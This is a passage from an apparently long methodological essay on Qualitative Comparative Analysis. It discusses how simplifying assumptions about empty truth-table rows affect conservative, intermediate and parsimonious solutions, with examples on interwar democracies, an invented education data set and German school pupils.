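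Moore's chapter contains similar evidence for a different imaginary history, in which the government divided the plantations among the people who had been enslaved on them. In 1864 and 1865 the Northern army gave confiscated and abandoned land to more than 40,000 freed people. By the accounts Moore cites, they farmed it successfully until President Andrew Johnson returned it to its former owners, which makes it credible that small farms would have worked. A proposal in the House of Representatives to give freed families 40 acres each received only 37 votes, which suggests that Congress was far from adopting it. Neither fact shows whether the new farmers would still have had their land or the right to vote thirty years later.

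The planters' programme of 1860 is the best record for the plantations in the West. It shows what the planters wanted from the federal government, but not what they would have got once Northern workers and the remaining free farmers began to resist. Levy recommends short-term predictions for this reason, and asks researchers to consider whether people's reactions would have pushed history back towards its original course. Moore predicts a whole political era and does not discuss such reactions.

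Good records can also mislead researchers when a country has more than one route to the outcome. Schneider and Rohlfing illustrate this with a study of constitutional limits on governments in 43 parliamentary democracies. Hungary fits two of the combinations that lead to strong limits, and only one of them includes consensus democracy, a system in which parties share power widely. If Hungary had lacked consensus democracy, the other combination would still have predicted strong limits, and consensus democracy would wrongly appear to have no effect. They therefore advise researchers to choose cases that fit only one combination. Moore could not do this, because his counterfactual concerned only the United States. If mass parties offered the country a second route to democracy, it might have remained democratic without the war, even though the war helped make it democratic.

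## Impossible and contradictory assumptions in a study of interwar democracies

Moore defended his explanation of democracy with one hypothetical country, but a QCA of the same subject can require a dozen. Between the world wars, democracy collapsed in Germany, Italy and Spain and survived in Britain, Belgium and Finland. In a well-known data set on the period, 23 combinations of conditions have no observed cases. To produce the shortest explanation of survival, QCA software assumes that democracy would have survived under 12 of them. Schneider and Wagemann (2013), in *Doing Justice to Logical Remainders in QCA*, proposed rules for excluding indefensible assumptions. Critics reply that the rules either remove every assumption or rest on assumptions of their own.

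The data set builds on the work of Seymour Martin Lipset, an American sociologist who argued in 1959 that economic development helps democracies to last. It covers 18 European countries and five conditions:

- Development (D): national income per head is high.
- Urbanisation (U): more than half of the population lives in towns of at least 20,000 people.
- Literacy (L): more than three-quarters of the population can read.
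- Industrialisation (I): more than 30% of the labour force works in industry.
- Government stability (G): the country had fewer than ten cabinets during the period.

The cut-offs for the last four conditions come from R Documentation's *_Lipset*, a help page for QCA software, and belong to a yes-or-no version of the data. Schneider and Wagemann used a graded version, in which each country has a score between 0 and 1 on every condition and on the survival of democracy (S). A country belongs to the row that it resembles most:

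| Combination | Countries | Counts as survival (S) |
|---|---|---|
| DULIG | Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Netherlands, United Kingdom | yes |
| DuLiG | Finland, Ireland | yes |
| DuLIG | France, Sweden | no |
| DULIg | Germany | no |
| DuLIg | Austria | no |
| duLiG | Estonia | no |
| duLig | Hungary, Poland | no |
| duliG | Italy, Romania | no |
| dulig | Greece, Portugal, Spain | no |

France and Sweden both remained democracies, but their row, the third, does not count as survival because its consistency is below the required 0.8. Consistency measures the extent to which countries' survival scores are at least as high as their scores for belonging to the row, and the calculation includes countries that only partly belong. *Intermediate solutions in QCA analysis using R*, an online tutorial that works through the data, reports that Austria has a score of 0.43 for belonging to the row, because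 its governments were only slightly too unstable, but a survival score of 0.05. Partial matches like this lower the row's consistency to 0.71. The row is also too inconsistent to count as breakdown.

That leaves two successful rows, which differ in both urbanisation and industry, so the conservative solution can't shorten them:

DuLiG + DULIG → S

The parsimonious solution is

Di + UG → S

According to this formula, democracy survives in developed countries with little industry and in urbanised countries with stable governments. The formula omits literacy, although all eight surviving democracies had it. It looks odd partly because of the empty rows and partly because the row containing France and Sweden does not count as survival. If it did, the shortest formula would be DG, meaning that democracy survives in developed countries with stable governments. That is much closer to what one would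 expect from Lipset's theory.

### What the Enhanced Standard Analysis bars

In Schneider and Wagemann's Enhanced Standard Analysis, the researcher excludes every empty row that would require an untenable assumption before the software starts simplifying. An assumption is untenable if it describes something impossible, assigns both outcomes to the same empty row, or contradicts a claim that some condition is necessary.

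Their example of an impossible row is again the pregnant man, who appears in two of the eight rows of an imagined study of sex, pregnancy and sobriety. Software treats those rows like any other empty row, so the researcher has to find them. None of the 23 empty interwar rows is impossible in this sense. A rich, urban, industrial country where few people can read would be strange, but it is logically and biologically possible.

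Contradictory assumptions do occur in the interwar data. The shortest formula for the breakdown of democracy is d + g → s, so democracy breaks down in countries that are less developed or have unstable governments. The row dULIG describes a poor country with large towns, high literacy, plenty of industry and a stable government. The software assumes that democracy would survive there, which helps to produce the term UG. In the separate calculation for breakdown, it assumes that democracy would fail there, which helps to produce the term d. *Intermediate solutions in QCA analysis using R* finds eight such rows among the 12 that the parsimonious solution uses. Barring all eight gives

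DUG + DiG → S

Both terms now require development and a stable government.

The remaining rule applies only when the researcher claims that a condition is necessary. In graded data, a condition can count as necessary if the countries' scores on it are nearly always at least as high as their scores on the outcome. The usual threshold is 0.9, and literacy reaches 0.991 and stability 0.920. Schneider and Wagemann treat these two as the only necessary conditions. Development was also present in every surviving democracy, but it falls below the threshold because some survivors only just counted as developed. Czechoslovakia, for example, scores 0.89 on survival and 0.58 on development.

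Suppose the researcher claims only that literacy is necessary. Then no row with a small l may count as survival. Sixteen of the 32 rows have a small l. Two of them contain countries, the five in southern and eastern Europe where literacy was low, and democracy failed in all five. The other 14 are empty, and the claim bars every one. The parsimonious solution had used seven of those 14, and without them the software can no longer drop literacy:

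DLi + ULG → S

Five assumptions remain, all about literate countries. Adding the claim that stability is necessary brings the number of barred rows to 19 and gives ULG + DLiG → S, with three assumptions. If the researcher also bars the contradictory rows, one assumption is left, DULiG, and the formula becomes

DULG + DLiG → S

The row DULiG describes a country like Finland or Ireland but with larger towns. The assumption that democracy would survive in such a country is an easy counterfactual, because urbanisation should help. Even without the new rules, a researcher who expected all five conditions to favour democracy would accept this assumption and reject the other 11. In these data, then, the rules matter mainly to researchers who want the parsimonious solution, since those who already use the intermediate solution gain nothing from them.

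### Good assumptions that lengthen the formula

Schneider and Wagemann's second complaint is that the usual procedure considers an empty row only if it makes the formula shorter. The length of a formula has no bearing on whether an assumption about an unobserved country is true. Their theory-guided version of the analysis asks researchers to add any well-founded assumption, regardless of its effect on length. Cooper and Glaesser accept this proposal, though they reject much of the rest.

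If literacy and stability are both necessary, four empty rows remain available. Three of them shorten the formula. The fourth is duLIG, a literate and industrial country with a stable government but little wealth and few large towns. Suppose a researcher had good reason to think that democracy would survive there. Adding the row would give

ULG + DLiG + dLIG → S

The formula is longer because it covers a kind of country that the software did not use. It would be hard to find a good enough reason to include it, since Estonia had the same combination except for industry, and its democracy failed. The new term also makes poverty part of the explanation, because the row for France and Sweden, which differs from the added row only in development, counts as a failure.

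### Thiem's objection

Methodologists have since built the procedure into software, and *Qualitative Comparative Analysis Using R*, a beginner's guide by Oana, Schneider and Thomann, includes a function for it. The most damaging criticism came from the methodologist Alrik Thiem. In *Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2015), he argues that the procedure leads back to the conservative solution once researchers search for necessary conditions without bias.

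A condition can be necessary without being a cause. In one of Thiem's examples, wet streets are necessary for rain. Statements that join conditions with "or" can also be necessary. Thiem searched the interwar data for every such statement and found eight that reach the 0.9 threshold. One is u + I, because each surviving democracy either had few large towns or was industrial.

If u + I is necessary, democracy cannot survive in a country with large towns and little industry, which rules out DULiG, the one easy assumption. Three of Thiem's eight statements together rule out all 23 empty rows. The statement that literacy and stability are both necessary rules out 19, u + I rules out two more, and D + i ("developed or not industrial") rules out the last two. The software then has no assumptions to work with and returns the two original rows, DuLiG + DULIG.

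The same thing should happen in almost any truth table. No observed success falls in an empty row, so all the observed successes share the feature of not being in any given empty row. This feature is necessary by Thiem's definition, which rules out the assumption that the row would be a success.

Thiem then reanalysed 36 truth tables from 21 published studies. Four of them could not show the effect clearly or at all. One of these, for example, had no empty rows. In 29 of the other 32, the procedure barred every assumption that the parsimonious solution had used.

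### Which necessity claims count

Schneider (2018), in *Realists and Idealists in QCA*, replied that researchers should not accept a claim of necessity just because it passes a numerical threshold. The claim must hold with few exceptions, and Schneider objected that Thiem lowered the threshold to 0.75 for the reanalysis. The claim must also be informative and refer to something that makes sense as a concept.

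The statement D + u ("developed or not urbanised") fails the test of being informative. No country in the data was both poor and urbanised, so the statement is true of all 18. It scores 0.96 as a necessary condition for survival and 0.95 as one for breakdown, and it cannot help to explain why some countries kept their democracies. The statements u + I and D + i are also true of all 18 countries. Schneider uses a relevance score that falls when nearly every case has the condition, and rejects six of ten candidate statements because they score below 0.5. (Thiem's list has eight because it leaves out literacy and stability as separate entries.)

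Four candidates pass: literacy, stability, the two together, and D + U + I, which Schneider suggests a researcher might call "modernized society". The formula depends on which of them the researcher adopts:

| Claimed to be necessary | Empty rows barred | Formula for survival | Empty rows assumed to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Di + UG | 12 |
| D + U + I | 0 | Di + UG | 12 |
| G | 12 | UG + DiG | 8 |
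| L | 14 | DLi + ULG | 5 |
| L and G | 19 | ULG + DLiG | 3 |
| All eight of Thiem's statements | 23 | DuLiG + DULIG | 0 |

Schneider presents D + U + I (development, urbanisation or industry) as proof that a claim containing "or" need not lead to the conservative solution. The example is weaker than it looks because the claim rules out no empty rows. Four rows lack all three conditions, and all four contain countries.

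A better argument is that Thiem enforces all the statements at once, even though each one allows for some exceptions. Two of the eight are LG, which requires a surviving democracy to have a stable government, and D + g, which requires it to be either developed or unstable. Together they imply that it must be developed, a claim that Thiem's own test rejects because development alone does not reach 0.9. In another of the 21 data sets, with the threshold at 0.75, Schneider found that no case could satisfy all the accepted statements.

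So Thiem's result does not follow for researchers who apply Schneider's standards. But they still cannot choose conditions by score alone. Literacy scores 0.991 and u + I scores 0.989, so researchers can distinguish the two only by relevance and good sense. Relevance does not settle whether to choose literacy, stability or both together, and each choice leads to a different formula. To choose among those, a researcher needs a theory of how democracies survive.

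Schneider also criticises the methodologists he calls idealists, who hold that only conditions that cannot be removed from a formula are causes, and who therefore trust only the parsimonious solution. They see no point in a separate search for necessary conditions, because a perfect parsimonious solution already shows that at least one of its terms must be present for the outcome to occur. This reading requires that the whole formula pass as necessary, that each term pass as sufficient, and that no rival formula fit equally well. Real data seldom meet these requirements. Schneider derived parsimonious solutions from Thiem's 21 data sets, for the outcome and for its absence, at two thresholds each. Of these 84 analyses, 17 met all the requirements.

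The interwar formula, Di + UG, is one of the formulas that fail. It scores only 0.714 as a necessary condition and fits neither France nor Sweden. This is a practical problem for the idealists, since Schneider concedes that the case for the parsimonious solution is convincing within their theory of causation. But the count of 17 concerns how well formulas fit the observed cases, and it does not support any assumption about the unobserved ones.

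### Where the necessity claim comes from

Cooper and Glaesser raise a problem that Schneider's standards do not solve. High literacy looks necessary because no surviving democracy lacked it. But only two of the 16 possible combinations without high literacy contain any countries, and all five of those countries were also poor, with few large towns and little industry. Nobody has observed what happens to democracy in a country that lacks only high literacy.

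A researcher who calls literacy necessary for democracy in general must therefore presume that the 14 empty rows will stay empty or would be failures. The Enhanced Standard Analysis then uses the claim to decide that they would be failures. Rows that can never have cases cannot disprove the claim, but there is no reason to assume anything about them. If the rows could have cases, any one of those cases might disprove the claim, so the claim cannot be used to decide what their outcomes would be.

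An invented table from Cooper and Glaesser shows how two such claims can collide. It has three conditions, A, B and C, and the two rows with B but without A are empty:

| Combination | Outcome Y |
|---|---|
| ABC, ABc, AbC | yes |
| Abc, abC, abc | no |
| aBC, aBc | ? |

Every case with the outcome has A, so A looks necessary for Y, and the two empty rows would have to be failures. But every case without the outcome lacks B, so the absence of B looks necessary for failure, and the same two rows would also have to be successes. The procedure bars them from both formulas, in effect treating them as impossible. The formula for success is then AB + AC, even though the second claim implies that B alone is sufficient. The fishing data contain the same conflict, since advice looks necessary for success and inconvenience looks necessary for failure.

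Schneider argues that the procedure only stops researchers from contradicting their own claims. This defence is reasonable when a claim has support from outside the truth table, such as detailed studies of how illiteracy weakened particular democracies. When the table is the only support, requiring consistency means applying a guess about some empty rows to all the others.

### Whether any more cases could exist

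Researchers could test some of these guesses by adding countries. The 18 in the data set leave out Denmark, Norway and Switzerland, which stayed democratic throughout the interwar period, and Latvia, whose democracy ended in 1934. Any of the four might belong in a row that is now empty, and examining them would be better than assuming an outcome.

Researchers can also use cases from other periods, if democracies survive and fail in much the same way at different times. India held its first general election in 1951 and 1952, when fewer than one in five of its people could read. Its democracy then lasted more than twenty years, longer than the whole interwar period, before the government suspended many civil liberties in 1975. High literacy is therefore not necessary for a democracy to survive that long, even though every surviving democracy in the interwar data had it.

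A researcher can keep the claim about literacy by limiting it to Europe between the wars. Glaesser points out that, because this period is over, no further case can appear once the data include every country in it. Assumptions about the missing combinations are then out of place, including those that Schneider and Wagemann would allow. The conservative, intermediate and parsimonious solutions can all correctly describe the same countries at different levels of detail. Glaesser would have the researcher choose between them by studying how democracy survived in the countries that did exist and asking, for example, whether Finland's lack of industry had anything to do with it.

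## The argument for the simplest solution, from an invented example about education

Glaesser would choose between solutions by studying the cases, but the methodologists whom Schneider calls idealists think only the parsimonious solution can show what causes what. In *Parsimony and Causality*, the philosopher Michael Baumgartner (2015) supports this view with an argument about what a cause is, and then with a test. He invents a set of countries, decides in advance what causes a high level of education in them, and checks which solution contains those causes.

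### Causes as difference-makers

The argument starts from the Australian philosopher John Mackie's point that the things we call causes are rarely sufficient or necessary by themselves. The usual illustration is a fire, for which the political scientist Damonte lists four conditions, namely heat, oxygen, fuel, and missing or defective sprinklers. Suppose a dropped cigarette supplied the heat. It was insufficient by itself, because it would have gone out with nothing to burn. But it was a non-redundant part of the combination, because the other three conditions would not have started a fire without it. The whole combination was sufficient for the fire but unnecessary, since a faulty wire could have supplied the heat instead. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, which stands for an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A condition that is sufficient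 by itself also counts as a cause, since it has no parts to remove.

The argument depends mostly on the word "non-redundant", because a sufficient combination stays sufficient when other conditions are added to it. Suppose that every country with a high national income, strong left parties and few foreigners has a high level of education. Then every such country that also has a blond prime minister has a high level of education, so the four features together are sufficient too. Nobody would call the hair colour a cause, and it is redundant because the other three features are sufficient without it.

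Baumgartner tests whether each formula still fits when a condition is deleted. If it does, the condition makes no difference to the outcome, and a formula that contains it cannot be a list of causes. For a real cause, there are two matched cases somewhere, one with the condition and the outcome and one with neither, which is the kind of evidence used in Mill's method of difference.

In this argument, a solution is "parsimonious" if nothing more can be removed from it, even if another solution has fewer letters. In the fishing data, both i + SR and the longer i + CR + cS meet this condition, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

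### Eight kinds of country

The letters in the invented example have new meanings:

- A: a high share of the population is native.
- B: unions are strong.
- C: left parties are strong.
- D: national income is high.
- E: the level of education is high.

In this world, a country has a high level of education if it has A or D, and otherwise it does not. It has strong left parties if it has A or B, and otherwise it does not. So A produces both strong left parties and education, but the left parties themselves do nothing for education. A, B and D can vary freely and C follows from A and B, which leaves eight kinds of country:

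| Combination | A | B | C | D | High education (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ABCd | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AbCD | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AbCd | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| aBCD | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| aBCd | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| abcD | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| abcd | no | no | no | no | no |

Baumgartner supposes that a researcher has observed all eight combinations, with enough countries in each row and no measurement error, but does not know the rules that produced the data. He calls this an inverse search because it goes from known causes to data and back. If a method fails this test, the data cannot be the reason.

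For the conservative solution, the four rows with both A and C reduce to AC. The row aBCD differs from ABCD only in A, which gives BCD. No other successful row is close enough to abcD to shorten it. The result is

AC + BCD + abcD → E

It fits all eight rows, but as a list of causes it is wrong. It makes strong left parties a contributor to education in two terms and their absence a contributor in the third, although left parties have no effect on education in this world. The parsimonious solution is

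A + D → E

which is the rule that Baumgartner started from.

The intermediate solution depends on which empty rows the researcher accepts. Baumgartner thinks a researcher might find one of them, abCD, believable. Adding it gives AC + CD + abD → E, which is shorter than the conservative formula but still includes B and C. He concludes that an intermediate solution gives the true causes only when the researcher accepts every empty row used in the parsimonious solution, in which case the two solutions are identical.

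### Five rows that cannot exist

The parsimonious formula comes at a price if the researcher obtains it in the traditional way. QCA's rule of comparing rows in pairs comes from an algorithm called Quine-McCluskey, which engineers use to simplify electronic circuits. Because every deletion requires such a pair, the algorithm needs all eight rows that contain D to get from abcD to D, and the table has only four of them. To get from AC to A, it needs the four rows with A but without C, and the table has none of those. Two rows are on both lists, so the algorithm has to treat six empty rows as successes:

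| Empty rows assumed to have E | Could such a country exist? |
|---|---|
| ABCD's four counterparts without C: ABcD, ABcd, AbcD, Abcd | No, because A always produces strong left parties |
| aBcD | No, because B always produces strong left parties |
| abCD | Only if something other than A and B can also produce strong left parties |

The other two empty rows, aBcd and abCd, have neither A nor D and play no part.

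In Baumgartner's example, the algorithm can show that left parties have no effect on education only by assuming countries in which A fails to produce left parties, and the world under study contains no such countries. A researcher must therefore either accept false assumptions to get the right formula or reject them and get a formula that lists false causes. The pregnant man in Schneider and Wagemann's example is easy to recognise as impossible, but to recognise Abcd as impossible, a researcher would already have to know that A produces C.

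Baumgartner goes further and says that such assumptions make the result trivial, because anything follows from a contradiction. That overstates the problem. "A country has A without C" contradicts the rule that A produces C, but the algorithm never uses that rule, so no contradiction arises and it returns A + D rather than an arbitrary formula. The remaining problem is that a researcher cannot justify a finding by citing the education levels of countries that could not exist.

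### Removing conditions without filling rows

Baumgartner addresses this problem with Coincidence Analysis (CNA), a method he introduced in 2009. CNA removes a condition from a sufficient combination and checks whether any observed case has the remaining conditions but lacks the outcome. If none does, CNA leaves the condition out.

Only two rows in the education table, aBCd and abcd, lack the outcome. Starting from abcD, CNA can delete a, then b, then c, leaving only D, because neither of those rows contains D. Starting from AbCd, it can delete b, C and d, leaving only A, because neither row contains A. These deletions require no assumptions about any country that is missing from the table.

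Deleting letters from AbCd in a different order leaves bC, strong left parties with weak unions. No failing row has both features. Neither letter can be deleted, because the failing row aBCd has strong left parties and the failing row abcd has weak unions. So bC is sufficient for education and has no redundant letter, but it is not a cause. When unions are weak, only A can explain why the left parties are strong, and A also produces education. In such countries, strong left parties are a reliable sign of education but do not contribute to it.

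Mackie had found the same problem in an example about factory hooters. The hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, and workers in London then go home. If nothing except the time could have set the hooters off, their sounding is sufficient for the Londoners to leave, but it does not cause them to leave. In *cna*, the current guide to the CNA software, Baumgartner and Ambühl credit later philosophers with the fix, which is to remove redundant terms as well as redundant letters. In the education example, CNA first lists A + D + bC. Every country with a high level of education has A or D, so bC is redundant. A has to stay because ABCd has no D, and D has to stay because abcD has no A.

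CNA can also treat the other conditions as outcomes. From the same eight rows it finds that A + B → C, which explains why half of the truth table is empty. QCA handles one outcome at a time and would need a separate analysis.

QCA software has since dropped the traditional algorithm too. *Pseudo-counterfactual analysis*, a chapter of Adrian Dușa's manual for the QCA package, explains that the package looks for the simplest expressions that fit an observed success and no observed failure. In the education table, A and D pass at the first step. Once the formula is finished, the package works out which empty rows it covers and reports these as the simplifying assumptions. The motive for the change was speed, but the new procedure also saves memory. With 15 conditions, an early version needed about 15 megabytes where Quine-McCluskey needed 1.4 gigabytes. The package has included such a procedure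 since 2007, so the version Baumgartner used for his own formulas already had it.

That confirms his diagnosis, since the trouble lay in one algorithm, not in the parsimonious solution. The older description has remained in use longer than the algorithm, though. In *ThS-QCA*, Toyoda (2026) presents software that runs on Dușa's package, but still describes the parsimonious solution as the one that uses all logical remainders.

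The two methods often, but not always, return the same formula. *Special issue of Quality & Quantity on QCA and causation* (2021), a summary from COMPASSS, the main network of QCA researchers, includes work by Swiatczak on how the methods' algorithms produce different formulas. Glaesser notes that this happens with noisy data, which are common in social research, and suspects that the methods' different handling of consistency thresholds is partly responsible.

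### Whether a formula survives new cases

In *Critical Tension*, Dușa (2022) accepts the computation but not the conclusion about causes. He argues that sufficiency and parsimony work against each other and that a good solution has to accommodate both. A shorter formula covers unobserved cases that might turn out to lack the outcome. He therefore asks for "robust sufficiency", which a combination has only if its presence guarantees the outcome. A formula that meets this standard would still hold if new cases were discovered.

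Baumgartner, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency* (2021), finds two faults in the definition. First, it also requires that no part of the combination be sufficient. This is just the ordinary ban on redundant conditions, so the definition favours the parsimonious terms that Dușa distrusts. Second, no short list of conditions can guarantee an outcome in a society. In January 2020, for example, all the causes of economic growth in the best models were in place, but the pandemic then interrupted growth.

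In his repaired version, a combination is robustly sufficient if the outcome always follows under ideal circumstances, in which everything else the causes need is present and no outside cause interferes. He illustrates this with a city that has a hydroelectric plant and a nuclear plant. The city has electricity if either plant is running and its power line is intact. A strike could still cut the supply, so neither combination guarantees electricity in the real world, but each does when nothing else goes wrong.

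By this standard a combination may include conditions that make no difference to the outcome. "The hydroelectric plant is running, its line is intact and the nuclear plant is switched off" is robustly sufficient for electricity, although switching off the nuclear plant does not help. Such an extra condition is acceptable to someone who only wants a way to produce the outcome, but not to someone who wants to know its causes. The terms AC, BCD and abcD in the education example are all robustly sufficient in this sense, because in a world that obeys Baumgartner's rules no country will ever be a counterexample to them. They therefore predict the outcome reliably, although they are misleading as explanations of it.

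In one of Baumgartner's invented data sets about the power stations, the city has electricity in every observed case in which the nuclear plant is running, so the parsimonious solution treats a running nuclear plant as sufficient. But the data set happens to leave out three possible combinations in which the nuclear plant is running, its line is broken and the hydroelectric plant cannot supply the city either. The city would have no electricity in any of them. A running nuclear plant is therefore not sufficient for the electricity supply, although it is a cause of it, as the solution implies.

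So a formula can be right about causes but wrong about new cases, or the reverse. Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from using the same arrow both for claims about causes and for claims about new cases.

### Relevant, irrelevant and ambiguous conditions

If the solutions answer different questions, a researcher might as well read them together. Haesebrouck (2023), in *Relevant, Irrelevant, or Ambiguous?*, proposes exactly that. The parsimonious solution identifies conditions that the data show to be causally relevant. The conservative solution identifies conditions that are irrelevant in a given context, because observed cases had the outcome with and without them. Whatever the conservative solution keeps and the parsimonious solution drops is ambiguous. Applied to the education table, the proposal gives:

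| Conservative term | Relevant | Irrelevant in this context | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | A | B, D | C |
| BCD | D | A | B, C |
| abcD | D | none | a, b, c |

"Ambiguous" is a fair description of C. In the education table, A and B determine whether left parties are strong, so no two of the eight rows differ only in C. The table therefore contains no direct comparison that could show whether left parties matter.

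Haesebrouck would next use theory to say which ambiguous conditions are unlikely to be relevant. Suppose the researcher expects all four conditions to favour education. The absences a, b and c then have no plausible role, but strong left parties do. The procedure that Ragin and Sonnett used on the fishing agreements now gives

AC + D → E

In Baumgartner's world this formula is wrong because it includes left parties, but it fits all eight rows as well as A + D does. The two formulas give different results only for ABcd and Abcd, countries with a high share of natives, weak left parties and a low income, which cannot exist in that world.

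This weakens the test, because the parsimonious solution passed it thanks to the rule Baumgartner happened to choose. Suppose he had made AC + D the true rule, so that a high share of natives raised education only in combination with the strong left parties it also produced. The same eight kinds of country would exist, with the same levels of education, so the parsimonious solution would again be A + D, but this time it would leave out a real cause.

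The omission would not be a false claim as long as nobody reads the formula as complete. A and D are causes of education under either rule. Baumgartner and Ambühl state that formulas inferred from real data are inevitably incomplete, and that a condition's absence from a formula does not show it to be irrelevant. One pair of matched cases can show that a condition matters in some context, but a researcher would have to rule out every possible context to show that it is irrelevant. Baumgartner had already noted that a single extra row could turn C into a difference-maker. A country like AbCd but with weak left parties and a low level of education would be such a row.

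The difference between the two formulas matters in practice to anyone who can change the conditions. A + D implies that education would stay high if a government banned left parties in a country with a high share of natives and a low income, whereas AC + D implies that it would fall. The eight rows cannot settle which prediction is correct.

### Conservative solutions for close study of cases

Some researchers use QCA first, then examine individual cases closely to trace how the conditions led to the outcome. Álamos-Concha, Pattyn and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative solutions for progress*, recommend the conservative solution for this purpose. They had evaluated training programmes in Flanders that taught employees soft skills. Because many employees fail to apply such skills back at work, the researchers used QCA to find the combinations of conditions under which employees did apply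 them, then traced how this happened in successful cases.

They worry that a short formula puts unlike cases together. A condition such as the size of a firm may not start a process, but it may affect whether the process works or which process takes place. If the formula omits firm size, a researcher may trace the process in one large firm and wrongly assume that it also occurs in small firms. In the education example, the term D covers four kinds of country, three with strong left parties and one without. A high income might pay for state schools in the first three and for private schools in the fourth. The conservative solution keeps abcD separate, so the researcher knows to look at such a country as well.

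This is a good reason to keep the extra letters while choosing cases, but it doesn't make them causes. Álamos-Concha and colleagues urge extra caution about causal statements based on conservative solutions, and recommend producing all three types of solution whichever one the researcher interprets. Their advice is therefore compatible with most of Baumgartner's argument, but it conflicts with his demand that every study looking for causes present the parsimonious solution as its main result.

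By 2017 that disagreement had reached peer review, where some anonymous reviewers were rejecting papers only or mainly because they disapproved of the type of solution. On 14 August COMPASSS (2017) issued a statement against the practice, with Ragin and Dușa among the signatories. They told journal editors that the type of solution was not an acceptable reason for rejection, because methodologists had not settled the question and authors who followed an established protocol should not suffer for that. They also asked authors to justify their choice and recommended reporting all three solutions, for example in an appendix. The following month COMPASSS (2017) issued a notice about published reactions by Baumgartner and Thiem.

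The advice to report everything is sound because it lets readers see which letters depend on which solution. The reasoning is less consistent, because COMPASSS says that the experts have no conclusive answer and then cites a scientific consensus that all the solutions are empirically valid. Nobody disputes this if "valid" means only that each formula fits the observed cases. But Baumgartner denies that each formula can serve as a list of causes, and his argument is stronger. If a researcher can delete a letter without loss, its presence in the formula is not evidence that it stands for a cause, although it may still do so.

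### Predictions about the missing welfare state

CNA derives its formulas without assuming anything about empty rows, but the formulas can still apply to those rows. In the welfare-state table, CNA starts from LU (strong left parties and strong unions). It can delete the unions because no observed country has strong left parties without a generous welfare state. It cannot delete the left parties, because some countries have strong unions without a generous welfare state. The result is L → G, which requires no assumption about what would happen in a country with strong left parties and weak unions.

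Yet L → G, read as a general rule, predicts a generous welfare state in the missing kind of country, which is what the traditional algorithm would have assumed. The simplifying assumption is now part of the conclusion rather than a premise. Glaesser likewise regards the parsimonious solution as the only one that needs no assumptions, taking the data as given, but warns that it can be too inclusive because it covers cases that may turn out to lack the outcome.

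In the education example this does no harm. Five of the six empty rows that A + D covers can never contain a country, so no country can prove the formula wrong there. The welfare-state row might be empty for the same reason, if left parties cannot grow strong without unions, or it might be empty by chance. CNA deletes the union condition either way, because it checks only the observed cases for a counterexample. The absence of a counterexample is good evidence when the table includes every possible kind of case, as Baumgartner arranged, but much weaker evidence when some kinds are missing.

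Removing one row from his table shows how much depends on this. Suppose nobody had observed aBCd, the countries with strong unions and strong left parties but a low level of education. The only remaining failure is abcd, and each of the four conditions now looks sufficient by itself. Two formulas, A + D and C + D, fit the seven remaining rows, and neither would fit with a term removed. The second makes strong left parties a cause of education, which is false, but nothing in the data rules it out. Baumgartner warns that deficient data will mislead any method, and a careful user would report both formulas. But comparative research normally has missing rows, so the guarantee that holds for his eight rows seldom applies.

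He could reply that L → G, read causally, means only that strong left parties make a difference to welfare states in at least some circumstances. The table supports that claim, since among the countries with strong unions, those with strong left parties have generous welfare states and those with weak left parties don't. This reading implies nothing about countries with weak unions. But it brings strong unions back in as the condition under which left parties made a difference, and it no longer implies that strong left parties are enough for a generous welfare state.

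The conservative formula is also unsafe for drawing causal conclusions. If we read LU → G as saying that unions help produce generous welfare states, we are claiming that in some country with strong left parties, weaker unions would have led to a less generous welfare state. The 19 countries provide no evidence for that either.

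## Tests on German school data and simulations where the missing outcomes are known

Researchers can measure how often a solution is right about missing combinations only when they know the missing outcomes. Glaesser took a truth table with no empty rows, treated some rows as empty, and compared the resulting formulas with the one from the full table. Other methodologists invent the causes, as Baumgartner did in the education example, and use a computer to generate thousands of data sets from them. These studies rank the solutions differently, mainly because their criteria for a correct answer differ.

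### Sixteen kinds of pupil

Germany has traditionally sorted children into three types of secondary school, of which the Hauptschule is the most basic. Some pupils who start there still leave with a higher qualification than its ordinary certificate. Glaesser and Barry Cooper looked for the conditions behind this in 2011, using data on 149 pupils from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey:

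- M: the pupil is male.
- H: the primary school recommended a Hauptschule. A small h means that it recommended a higher type of school, although the pupil started in a Hauptschule anyway.
- C: at least one parent belongs to the professional and managerial class.
- E: at least one parent has an intermediate school certificate or better.

The outcome Y is moving up to a higher qualification. Because the data are yes-or-no, a row's consistency is simply the share of its pupils who moved up, and a row counts as a success if that share is at least 0.8:

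| Combination | Pupils | Moved up | Share | Success (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mhCE | 9 | 8 | 0.889 | yes |
| mhcE | 15 | 13 | 0.867 | yes |
| MhCE | 15 | 12 | 0.800 | yes |
| MhcE | 17 | 13 | 0.765 | no |
| MhCe | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | no |
| mhce | 8 | 4 | 0.500 | no |
| MHCe | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | no |
| Mhce | 7 | 3 | 0.429 | no |
| mHce | 15 | 6 | 0.400 | no |
| MHCE | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | no |
| MHce | 17 | 5 | 0.294 | no |
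| mHcE | 11 | 3 | 0.273 | no |
| MHcE | 13 | 3 | 0.231 | no |
| mHCE | 6 | 1 | 0.167 | no |
| mHCe | 2 | 0 | 0.000 | no |
| mhCe | 1 | 0 | 0.000 | no |

Of the three successful rows, mhCE and MhCE differ only in gender, which gives hCE. The rows mhCE and mhcE differ only in class, which gives mhE. The formula for the full table is therefore

hCE + mhE → Y

The test uses as its benchmark a formula that says pupils moved up if they had a recommendation for a higher school and a well-educated parent, and also had a higher-class parent or were girls. The formula does not fully explain who moved up in German schools. Of the 149 pupils, 77 moved up. The formula covers 33 of them, along with 6 pupils who did not move up.

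### Hiding the nine smallest rows

In a small row, one wrong record can change the result, so a cautious researcher might exclude such rows. Glaesser repeated the analysis without the nine rows that contain fewer than ten pupils. This removed 46 pupils and left two successful rows and five unsuccessful ones.

| Analysis | Formula for moving up | Hidden rows covered | Of these, real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
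| Full table | hCE + mhE | none hidden | |
| Conservative | mhcE + MhCE | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | hCE + mhE | 1 | 1 |
| Parsimonious | C + mh | 8 | 1 |

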